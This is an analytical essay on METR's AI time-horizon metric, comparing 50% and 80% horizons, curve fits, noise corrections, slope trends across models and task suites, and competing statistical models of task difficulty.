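Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the model is also good at other optimisation problems. Even so, a handful of long tasks account for several hours of its 50% horizon.

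Calculating back from METR's noise corrections gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes with the public tasks and about 51 without them. The 50% horizon shrinks by a larger factor, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon falls from about 10 to about 8.

### Other curves, and the width of the gap

METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit, most of which reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks. Besides the 99.5% ceiling, the Cauchy curve and a slope shared by all models, they include:

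- a version of the ceiling model that allows repeated runs of a task to be correlated;
- a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts and which treats a failed task as a death;
- logistic and Cauchy curves that minimise squared error, so that a confident wrong prediction costs at most 1 instead of an unlimited amount;
- a monotone spline with 15 joints, and isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises with length;
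- local regression, and a plain average over all tasks within a factor of two in length.

The reasonable alternative curves give 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differ by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. Most of these curves narrow the gap between the two horizons. Estimates for other models are generally less sensitive to the choice of curve.

METR also fitted more flexible curves, called splines, to each model separately. These predicted unseen tasks less well than the logistic with a shared slope, because one model's results are a small sample. Nguyen and Fithian improved on that logistic by fitting one spline to all models together. METR concluded that reasonable alternatives generally give estimates within its published confidence intervals, but some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for models with horizons of 2–15 minutes fall outside them.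 For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves are almost the same as the shared-slope logistic.

METR also combined the noise correction with several of the curves. The table shows its corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 and the ratios calculated from them. The ratios before correction are approximate because they come from METR's rounded percentages.

| Curve | Ratio before correction | Corrected h50 | Corrected h80 | Corrected ratio | Corrected ratio, private tasks only |
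| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard logistic | 10 | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 9 | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Weibull | 10 | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Logistic with shared slope | 5 | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 | 5.3 |

If the correction is roughly right, the published gap for Opus 4.6 is nearly twice as wide as it should be. Most of the error is in the 50% horizon, which is too high because noise and failures on easy tasks push it up when it is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. For weaker models, the same two distortions mainly lower the 80% horizon, which widens the gap by a smaller factor.

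The ratio between the shared-slope curve's 50% and 80% horizons stays at about 5, because the correction lowers both by 6%. However, extra noise should flatten a shared slope too, and push the two horizons apart. METR probably kept the slope constant while it added the noise. If so, the shared-slope figures do not test whether noise had already flattened the slope. None of the corrections accounts for differences in difficulty for AI among tasks of the same length, which would flatten the curve even if every human time were exact.

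## Slopes measured on METR's tasks, and whether they drift

On METR's tasks, most models released between 2023 and 2025 have slopes of about 0.5 to 0.7 per doubling, so their 80% horizons are four to seven times shorter than their 50% horizons. Several of the newest models have flatter curves, with slopes between 0.4 and 0.5. Either the pattern of AI agents' successes and failures has changed, or the tasks and the fitting method make the curves look flatter. There isn't yet enough data to tell which explanation is right.

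### Slopes from METR's own fits

A measured slope depends on the model, the task suite and the version of the fit, so the rows below are comparable only within a group. The uncorrected fits include the penalty on steep curves that METR removed in March 2026.

| Suite and fit | Model | Released | h50 | h80 | h50 / h80 | Slope per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TH1.0, uncorrected | GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 s | 10 s | 3.5 | 0.77 |
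| | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | 58 s | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| | GPT-4 (November) | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min | 1.4 min | 5.9 | 0.54 |
| | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 1.7 min | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| | o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 min | 21 min | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| | Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 109 min | 15 min | 7.1 | 0.49 |
| | GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 min | 27 min | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 173 min | 32 min | 5.4 | 0.57 |
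| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 min | 27 min | 10.6 | 0.41 |
| TH1.1, uncorrected | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 5.7 | 0.55 |
| | GPT-4 (November) | Nov 2023 | 3.6 min | 34 s | 6.4 | 0.52 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 4 min | 29 s | about 8 | about 0.45 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 63 min | 14 | 0.37 |
| TH1.1, corrected | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 10 | 0.41 |

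Most of the 50% horizons on TH1.0 come from METR's announcement of the new suite. The TH1.0 ratios come from a list that a reader posted under the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*. Dividing the 50% horizons by these ratios gives the 80% horizons. The post's author thinks the reader's figures contain some rounding error. For Opus 4.5, at least, the division gives 27 minutes, which matches METR's published figure as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

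In the TH1.0 rows, the slope barely drifts from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Over those 32 months, the 50% horizon grew 32-fold and the 80% horizon 33-fold. Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but had a wider gap between the two horizons. Its 50% horizon was two-thirds longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, and its 80% horizon was five minutes shorter.

The curve for Opus 4.5 is flat because the model's success rate did not fall steadily as tasks got longer. According to *how to game the metr plot*, the model did well on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, but its accuracy on tasks of two to four hours was still low. A logistic curve cannot dip and then rise again, so it can fit such results only by flattening.

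On TH1.1, the curve for Opus 4.6 is flatter than those of the two GPT-4 models. The March correction raised its slope from 0.37 to 0.41 per doubling. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, also had a flat curve, with a slope of about 0.45, though METR's rounding of its 50% horizon means the slope could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.49.

### Are the models approaching a human slope?

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that model slopes are flattening towards the human slope. METR recorded how often its paid participants completed each task, and a logistic fit to their results gives a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.39 per doubling. People's success falls more slowly with task length than most models' success does. The curve predicts that people complete 22% of 16-hour tasks and about 3% of month-long ones.

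The post proposes a different time horizon, the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's participants. This is the point where the two curves cross. If each curve has the form log-odds = α − b log₂ t, the crossing point H satisfies

log₂ H = (α_model − α_human) / (b_model − b_human)

GPT-5 has α = 4.1 and b = 0.58, and the participants have α = 2.55 and b = 0.39. Calculated from the unrounded values, their success curves cross at 269 minutes. GPT-5 is more reliable than the participants on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones.

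This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It can also become infinite, because the formula's denominator approaches zero as the model's slope approaches the human slope. Beyond that point, the model beats people at every task length. The post therefore fits a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and that date comes out as 2 September 2026.

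The author compares the hyperbola with an exponential using Akaike weights, which divide support between competing curves after penalising extra parameters. For the human-relative horizon, the hyperbola has a weight of 0.99. For the ordinary 50% horizon, the exponential is slightly ahead, at 0.55 to 0.45. The author warns that the weights are sensitive to which models are in the sample.

The argument depends on whether slopes are flattening. For OpenAI's models, excluding GPT-2 and GPT-3, a linear fit of slope against release date explains about 30% of the variation in slope (p ≈ 0.04). Across all companies, the trend became statistically significant only after the author added Opus 4.5. Extrapolating the slope trend alone gives a much later date for reaching the human slope, around 2029.

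The reader who listed the ratios objected that they show no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The list has twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with ratios between 3.5 and 6.8. When the ratios are converted to slopes, a straight line fitted against release date explains 23% of the variation, close to the author's figure. Without GPT-3.5, the line explains less than 1%. The trend in OpenAI's models therefore comes almost entirely from the oldest one, whose estimate is also among the least certain. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so METR tested a substitute and gave it the original's release date. The author accepts that there is a case for excluding GPT-3.5.

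The effect on the human-relative horizon is even larger for Opus 4.5. Its slope of 0.40 is almost the same as the human slope, which gives it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The author warns against taking the larger figure literally, because the formula is extremely sensitive to small errors when the model and human slopes are close.

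The human slope is also uncertain, because METR considers its participants poorly motivated on long tasks. The post tests what happens if motivated people would complete 50% or 80% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. With α kept at 2.55, these success rates imply human slopes of 0.26 and 0.12, much flatter than any model's. In the 50% case, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The predicted date for overtaking people moves much less, to December 2026 in the 50% case and April 2027 in the 80% case.

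A flatter slope is not an improvement in itself. For a one-minute task, log₂ t is zero, so the log-odds of success equal α. At that length, the fitted curves predict 98% success for GPT-5, 96 to 97% for Opus 4.5 and 93% for the participants. Opus 4.5 resembles the human curve partly because it is less reliable than GPT-5 on short tasks. The same reader suspected this, and the author agreed that Opus 4.5 has a somewhat worse α than the GPT-5 models.

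### Why one shared slope predicts best

In its note on modelling assumptions, METR tested whether giving each model its own slope improves predictions. It removed all of one model's attempts on one task family, refitted the curve to the remaining data and predicted the missing results. It repeated this for every combination of model and family. A logistic with one slope for all models scored best on both squared error and likelihood.

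After removing the penalty that pulled models' slopes towards zero, METR tried one that pulled them towards their average instead. Predictions improved as the new penalty got stronger, so METR took it to its limit, where every model has the same slope. METR's horizons for Opus 4.6 under this fit imply a shared slope of about 0.58 per doubling.

This result shows that the separate slope estimates are noisy, but not that the true slopes are equal. Fitting one shared slope avoids most of the error in estimating each model's slope separately, but the shared slope is wrong for each model by the distance between that model's true slope and the average. The shared slope predicts better whenever these distances are smaller than the estimation errors.

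The errors in the fitted slopes are probably large. Suppose the suite amounts to 80 independent tasks, spread evenly on a log scale from one minute to 30 hours. If a model has a true slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon in the middle of that range, the standard error of its fitted slope is about 0.13, so 95% of estimates would fall between roughly 0.35 and 0.85. The error is larger for a model whose horizon is near the end of the suite.

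With errors of that size, the shared slope would still give better predictions even if true slopes had a standard deviation of 0.1. Most models would then have true slopes between 0.4 and 0.8, and 80% horizons 3 to 11 times shorter than their 50% horizons. The shared slope is a good choice for predicting an unseen result, but it could be badly wrong for a particular model's 80% horizon.

The comparison is also weak evidence about whether slopes drift, because METR tested only one slope shared by all models and a separate slope for each of 20 models. It did not test a slope that changes steadily with release date. Such a slope would need just one more parameter than the shared slope, so it would add far less noise than 20 separate slopes and could predict better than either alternative.

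### Slopes change with the task suite

Zhao fitted curves to the public data from both suites, mainly to study how agents fail within a task. The slope β was above 1 per natural-log unit (0.69 per doubling) for 15 of 32 models on TH1.0 but for only one of 20 on TH1.1. Differences between the two sets of models could account for part of the contrast, but four of the strongest models appear in both sets, and all four have flatter curves on TH1.1.

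| Model | Slope per doubling, TH1.0 | Slope per doubling, TH1.1 | h50 / h80, TH1.0 | h50 / h80, TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.61 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

The average slope of these four models fell by 17%, from 0.70 to 0.58, although the models had not changed. A chart combining older models' slopes from TH1.0 with newer models' slopes from TH1.1 would therefore show a flattening trend caused by the change in task suite.

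METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, but that probably had little effect. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software and got nearly the same 50% horizons. For o3, they were 116 and 119 minutes.

Noisier human times explain only a small part of the fall. TH1.1 has a larger share of tasks with estimated times, 29% compared with 12%. If all the other tasks had two successful timings each, the extra estimates would flatten the slope by only 2–3%, according to the formula for noise in a predictor.

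A better explanation is that the new tasks move the models' horizons further apart. The horizons of the first GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 4.7 doublings apart on TH1.0 and 5.9 on TH1.1, an increase of 27%. If both models had the same slope, the gap between them in log-odds would be the slope multiplied by the number of doublings. For that gap to stay the same with 27% more doublings, the slope would have to fall by 21%. This is close to the 17% fall in Zhao's fits. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

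Zhao's fits also cast doubt on the flat curve that METR published for Opus 4.5. METR's uncorrected fit on TH1.0 gives the model a slope of 0.41 and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, while Zhao's gives 0.69 and 132 minutes. Zhao uses no penalty, counts only tasks with at least two runs, and recalculates the remaining tasks' weights. The penalty alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since removing it from METR's own fits cut recent 50% horizons by no more than 20%. Both analyses are reasonable, but Opus 4.5, the model that made the trend across companies statistically significant, is an outlier only in METR's.

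### The newest models on TH1.1

Zhao lists ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes on TH1.1, all fitted the same way. The 80% horizons and slopes in this table follow from the published values of h50 and 1/β.

| Model | Released | h50 | h80 | h50 / h80 | Slope per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 188 min | 41 min | 4.6 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100 min | 20 min | 4.9 | 0.60 |
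| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 100 min | 23 min | 4.3 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 241 min | 42 min | 5.7 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 218 min | 55 min | 4.0 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 336 min | 68 min | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 294 min | 52 min | 5.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 1,029 min | 129 min | 8.0 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | 465 min | 63 min | 7.4 | 0.48 |
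| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 664 min | 68 min | 9.8 | 0.42 |

The three newest models have the three flattest curves. If slope were unrelated to release date and the errors were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 120. But the errors are not independent, because the models attempt the same tasks. A few long problems that happen to suit AI agents would flatten the curves of all the strongest models.

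The three models with the flattest curves also have the longest 50% horizons. Across the ten models, 1/β has a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the 50% horizon and 0.65 with release date. Some of the correlation with the horizon arises because both numbers come from the same fit, so an error that flattens a strong model's curve also lengthens its 50% horizon. This pattern would be expected if curves flatten as a model's horizon nears the length of the suite's longest tasks, where failures on easy tasks and errors in the human times have the most influence.

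These estimates are fragile. Zhao's 50% horizon for GPT-5.2 is 17 hours, while METR's is about six, based on Lee's description of METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 as twice its estimate for GPT-5.2. Zhao gives no confidence intervals for the slopes.

A model's slope can also change just because its horizon moves to a different part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A straight line drawn through that curve would tend to be shallow for a model with a horizon of a few minutes and steeper for one with a horizon of a few hours. The early models in METR's TH1.1 fits have somewhat shallow slopes, from about 0.45 to 0.55, while Zhao's slopes for the seven models released between April and November 2025 are between 0.55 and 0.70. This is only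 weak evidence, because the comparison mixes two kinds of fit and the penalty still flattened METR's slopes.

### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes a section of robustness checks and two appendices, one on how METR estimated task difficulty and one with diagnostics for time horizons. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had urged people to read horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially once benchmarks include longer tasks.

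At a slope of 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 20% of the time on tasks of about 60 hours, twice the length of the longest task in TH1.1. Testing models on tasks that long would show directly whether the lower half of the curve is as flat as the failures on short tasks make it look.

The new tasks are also of a different kind, so slopes fitted to them are harder to compare with those from TH1.1. In one open-ended task described by Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. If the horizon fit includes tasks like this and most of them are long, success will fall faster with task length, and the curves will steepen even if the models are the same. Noise in the estimated times of the long tasks would instead flatten the curves.

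### What the data allow

A constant slope describes METR's results well up to November 2025. The evidence for flattening on TH1.0 comes mainly from GPT-3.5 at one end and Opus 4.5 at the other, and both are doubtful. A slope of about 0.6 per doubling is a reasonable assumption for models released between 2023 and late 2025, though individual models may differ from it by 0.1 or more.

The flatter curves of the 2026 models could be real. METR's corrections for noise in the human times raise the slope of Opus 4.6 from 0.41 to about 0.54, which would put it close to GPT-5 in Zhao's fits. But the same noise also flattens the curves of earlier models. METR roughly guesses that their 80% horizons should be about 20% longer. That would lower the average ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon from 4.9 to 4.1 for the seven 2025 models before GPT-5.2, and raise their typical slope to about 0.7.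 On these estimates, the corrections shrink the difference in horizon ratio between Opus 4.6 and the earlier models but don't eliminate it. The remaining difference is weak evidence of drift, because the correction for earlier models could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

The data are also consistent with a flattening followed by a steepening, but the limits of TH1.1 could produce that pattern artificially. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. If a model's 50% horizon is known only to be at least 16 hours, its horizon ratio also has only a lower limit. For example, if the 80% horizon were three hours, the ratio would be at least 5.3. A ratio of exactly 5.3 would bring the slope back to 0.58, but a true 50% horizon of 32 hours would make the ratio 10.7 and the slope 0.41, the same as for Opus 4.6.

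A direct test of drift would fit all the models on one suite together, let the slope change steadily with release date, and check whether this predicts results on unseen task families better than a constant slope does. It would also need to let the slope depend on the 50% horizon, because the newest models are mostly the ones with horizons closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. On TH1.1, release date and closeness to that limit are so strongly correlated that the test would probably be inconclusive without longer tasks.

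## Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. METR's success curve averages over all the tasks of each length, so it falls more gradually than it would if tasks of the same length were equally difficult. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends partly on how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

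### Averaging steep curves

Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of easy, average and hard tasks at every length. An easy task is as difficult as an average task one-eighth as long, and a hard task is as difficult as an average task eight times as long. The slope β is 2 for each group (1.39 per doubling of task length), so within a group the 80% horizon is half the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon is eight hours for easy tasks, one hour for average tasks and seven and a half minutes for hard tasks.

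| Human time | Easy tasks | Average tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.75 min | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| 7.5 min | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% |
| 15 min | 100% | 94% | 20% | 71% |
| 30 min | 100% | 80% | 6% | 62% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 94% | 20% | 0% | 38% |

For all tasks together, the 50% horizon is still one hour, but the 80% horizon is 8.8 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for average tasks. The horizon ratio rises from 2 to 6.8, the same as for a logistic curve with a slope of 0.5 per doubling of task length. METR measures slopes close to 0.5 for real models, but every task in this example has a much steeper curve.

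The 50% horizon stays the same because the effects of easy and hard tasks cancel out. For one-hour tasks, the success rate is 48 points higher on easy tasks than on average ones, and 48 points lower on hard tasks. For 30-minute tasks, the model passes 80% of average tasks, so easy tasks can add at most 20 points, while hard tasks subtract 74.

The averaged curve is no longer logistic. It steepens on very short tasks, where the model can do even the hard ones. The 99% horizon for all tasks in the example is 78 seconds, but a logistic curve through the 50% and 80% horizons would give 6 seconds.

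If difficulty follows a bell curve at each length, a standard approximation gives the flattening:

measured slope ≈ slope for equally difficult tasks / √(1 + 0.35 s²)

Let s be the standard deviation of difficulty among tasks of the same length, in log-odds. Suppose the slope is 1.0 per doubling of task length when tasks of the same length are equally difficult, and a task one standard deviation harder than average is like an average task four times as long. That is two doublings, so s = 2, and the measured slope falls to about 0.65. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rises from 2.6 to 4.4. Errors in the recorded human times have a similar effect.

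A success curve can therefore flatten without the model becoming less reliable at any task. This could happen if METR added tasks with a wider range of difficulty, or if a new model improved greatly at some kinds of work and only slightly at others.

### Two meanings of an 80% success rate

An 80% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that a model succeeds on 80% of its tries at each task, or that it always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. Both cases produce the same success curve, but running each task several times would distinguish them.

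| Result | 80% chance on every task | 80% of tasks always succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on one try | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in three tries | 99% | 80% |
| Four successes in four tries | 41% | 80% |

If the model has an 80% chance of succeeding at every task, a user who can recognise a correct answer should try again after a failure. Retrying is useless if the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, and it is then better to learn which tasks it can't do.

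METR puts its own results somewhere in between. On about two-thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model had the same result every time. If it had an even chance of passing each task, six independent runs would all have the same result on only 3% of tasks. With more tries, GPT-5 would probably fail some of the tasks it always passed, since it has a 53% chance of passing all six runs of a task on which its success rate is 90%.

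Across the whole suite, all of a model's runs on a task have the same outcome in 83% of cases, while Nguyen and Fithian would expect about 60% if the runs were independent. The expected figure is already high because many tasks are much too easy or too hard for a particular model.

A task can have consistent results because it is hard for every model or because it happens to suit one model. Nguyen and Fithian allow for both by giving each task its own difficulty and letting a model's runs on the same task be correlated after accounting for that difficulty.

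METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also includes a fit with correlated runs, but assumes a correlation of only 0.1. With that correlation, six runs of a task that a model has an even chance of completing would all succeed or all fail about 9% of the time, far less often than GPT-5's runs did. The fit therefore provides little evidence of how much the correlation matters.

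In *The reliability gap* (2026), a preprint that Zhao summarises, Merlet Echavarría measured consistency in terms of task length by fitting curves to the chance that four runs of a task all succeed. The task length at which this chance is 50% was shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of 2.33 on TH1.0 and 2.39 on TH1.1 (geometric means over models).

If a model always passed or always failed each task, its four-run horizon would equal its ordinary one. If all tasks of a given length were equally difficult and runs were independent, a model would need an 84% success rate to pass four times in a row half the time. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, this would make the four-run horizon 6.8 times shorter than the ordinary one. The measured ratios fall between these two cases, slightly closer to the first on a log scale.

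The same slope gives a success rate of about 68% on tasks 2.4 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If runs were independent, four runs at that rate would all succeed about a fifth of the time, but in METR's data all four succeed half the time. Much of the failure rate at a given length therefore comes from tasks that a model fails repeatedly.

### Typical and marginal horizons

In February 2026, Moss estimated how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, using a Bayesian version of item response theory. This method combines the data with prior assumptions to give a range of plausible values for every quantity. Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a discrimination, which determines how sharply success rises with ability. A task's difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random amount.

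The random amount has a standard deviation of 1.51 on Moss's difficulty scale. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as difficult as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder is as difficult as an average task about 23 times as long. Human time is a poor guide to the difficulty of any single task, though it is still useful across a suite whose tasks take from seconds to 30 hours.

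With this much variation, Moss argues, an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways:

- The typical horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length.
- The marginal horizon is the length at which a model has an expected success rate of 80% on a randomly chosen task.

In the example above, the typical 80% horizon is 30 minutes and the marginal one is 8.8 minutes. Moss considers the marginal horizon more useful in practice, because someone choosing a task usually knows only roughly how long it would take a person. A user who can recognise and avoid the kinds of task that are hard for a model could get 80% success on longer tasks.

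In Moss's fits, the two definitions give the same 50% horizon but very different 80% horizons. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in the table come from Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's 2025 paper, who compared Moss's chart with METR's estimate at the time. He believed the last point on the chart was Opus 4.5.

| Model | Moss, typical h80 | METR, h80 | Moss, marginal h80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
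| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 min | about 15 min | 0.8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 110 min | 42 min | about 5 min |

Moss treated METR's horizons as roughly typical horizons and concluded that they overstate what models can do at 80% success by about a factor of ten. The best models had marginal horizons of around six minutes. Moss found this rather short but believable, because models often need several rounds to understand exactly what a user wants.

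The choice of definition has less effect on forecasts. Moss estimated when the 80% horizon would reach one month under three assumptions about growth. The marginal horizon gets there 11 to 20 months later than the typical one, because it is lower by a roughly constant factor and grows at the same rate.

### The replies from METR

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. The curve at one hour depends on every run of every task of about that length, including the hard ones. METR could not have calculated a typical horizon, because it never estimates the average difficulty of tasks at each length.

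Kwa also expected the correction to go in the opposite direction, raising METR's 80% horizon. Removing the noise in the human times would raise it to the true marginal horizon, and also removing the differences in difficulty would raise it further, to the typical horizon.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR and wrote its note on modelling assumptions, agreed. A statistical model that gives tasks separate difficulties has to average over them to get a marginal horizon. METR's model has no separate difficulties, so it fits the average directly, as closely as a logistic curve can.

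Barry built his own Bayesian model and used the marginal definition. For recent AI models, his model's 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. Its 50% horizons were also often somewhat longer, so part of the difference may come from how he selected the data. He thought most of the estimates were within the range of uncertainty.

Barry guessed that Moss had overestimated the variation in difficulty by treating timed and estimated human times alike. Errors in the experts' estimates look like differences in difficulty. Barry modelled timed and estimated tasks separately and defined his horizons only for tasks that people had completed.

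Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's horizons as typical, but did not at first accept that they were marginal. A marginal horizon requires averaging over the random difficulties, which METR's method does not do explicitly, so Moss suggested that METR's 80% horizon might be "something else entirely". Barry answered that he meant only that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, and that he and Moss agreed that a model with random difficulties must average over them.

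Kwa and Barry correctly argue that METR's curve estimates an average over easy and hard tasks, because it is fitted to the pass rates of all tasks. This is true whether or not the formula includes difficulty. METR's local regression for Claude Opus 4.6 supports this, since it gave an 80% horizon within a few minutes of the standard one. If the marginal horizon were ten times shorter, Opus 4.6 would fail many more short tasks than it does.

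Moss's estimate of the variation in difficulty also seems too small to produce such short marginal horizons. According to Moss's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 80% of the time on 21-minute tasks of average difficulty. A 0.8-minute task would be equally hard only if it were as difficult as an average task 26 times as long, which is 2.1 standard deviations above the average for its length. If difficulty follows a bell curve, only about 2% of 0.8-minute tasks are that hard. Claude should succeed more than 80% of the time on the other 98%, so its overall success rate on 0.8-minute tasks should be well above 80%.

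METR's 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes. Combining this with Moss's typical 80% horizon and variation in difficulty gives a marginal 80% horizon of about 11 minutes, a little below METR's 15 minutes and far above 0.8 minutes.

Something other than difficulty must therefore account for most of the drop in Moss's figures. One possible cause is that discrimination varies from task to task in Moss's model. On a task with low discrimination, success stays near 50% over a wide range of abilities. Barry noted that a marginal horizon must also account for this variation in discrimination, but the variation would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap. Kwa said he wasn't sure why Moss's marginal horizons were so short, and no one in the exchange resolved the question.

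Which human times to use is also unsettled. Barry's definition avoids the errors in expert estimates, which makes sense for measuring ability. But someone deciding whether to give a job to an AI model usually has only an estimate of how long it would take a person, so a horizon that includes those errors may better predict whether the model will succeed.

Moss thinks any careful estimate should treat the true human times as unknown. But the public data have only one time per task, so the resulting 80% horizons would depend heavily on prior assumptions. METR's March 2026 note mentions Bayesian models and separate task difficulties as possible improvements. Barry had not explored them enough to present results, but thought they were unlikely to move the horizons outside METR's published confidence intervals.

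### A curve that bends

Moss's model assumes that average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption in two statistical models, which they fitted to results from 26 AI systems on TH1.1. Their Model 1 has the form

log-odds = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. It is a spline that never decreases as tasks get longer. All AI systems share f and the slope β, but each has its own ability α. If f were a straight line, this would be the shared-slope logistic.

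Model 2 replaces f(log₂ t) with a separate difficulty for each task:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect is a random amount that all tasks in a family share, and the task effect is a random amount for a single task. The size of both can vary with task length. Nguyen and Fithian average over the two effects to get a success curve, so their horizons are marginal in Moss's sense.

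Model 2 includes differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length and averages over them explicitly. For the strongest AI systems, it closely matches the shared-slope logistic, which is further evidence that METR's 80% horizons are not off by a factor of ten. Unlike Moss's model, Model 2 has no separate discrimination parameter for each task.

Nguyen and Fithian tested both models on held-out data. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups at a time and predicted the results in the fifth. They used four scores: one for horizons near 50%, one for horizons near 80%, and two for the whole success curve. They calculated each score three times, weighting the tasks differently each time.

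Models 1 and 2 had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 combinations. The shared-slope logistic beat METR's standard method on 11 and did worse only on the 50% score with all tasks weighted equally.

The improvement is mostly in AI systems with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most systems, there is too little data to show which method is better. The scores are good evidence that the curve bends, but weak evidence that the bend changes the 80% horizons of today's best models.

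### What the flat stretch does to the ratio

The bend is a nearly flat stretch of f between 2 and 30 minutes. To see how it affects the horizon ratio, suppose the slope is 0.1 per doubling in that range and 0.7 everywhere else. These slopes are illustrative, not Nguyen and Fithian's estimates. The example also assumes that all AI models have the same curve apart from differences in ability.

| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | h50 / h80 |
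| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 min | 30 s | 3.9 |
| 4 min | 34 s | 7.1 |
| 8 min | 37 s | 13 |
| 30 min | 45 s | 40 |
| 1 hour | 1.5 min | 40 |
| 2 hours | 30 min | 3.9 |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 3.9 |

As the 50% horizon grows from 2 to 30 minutes, the 80% horizon gains only 15 seconds. A small improvement in ability moves the 50% horizon across the flat stretch but barely changes success on shorter tasks. When the 50% horizon then doubles from one hour to two, the 80% horizon crosses the same stretch and becomes 20 times longer. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rises to 40 and falls back to 3.9, although the models differ only in ability.

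Nguyen and Fithian's spline bends more gradually, and real models would show smaller jumps. METR's fits give ratios of roughly 5 to 8 for models with 50% horizons of a few minutes, but a straight line cannot capture a ratio that changes with the horizon. If the stretch is as flat as in the example, METR's 80% horizons could be several times too long for models with 50% horizons between about 10 minutes and two hours.

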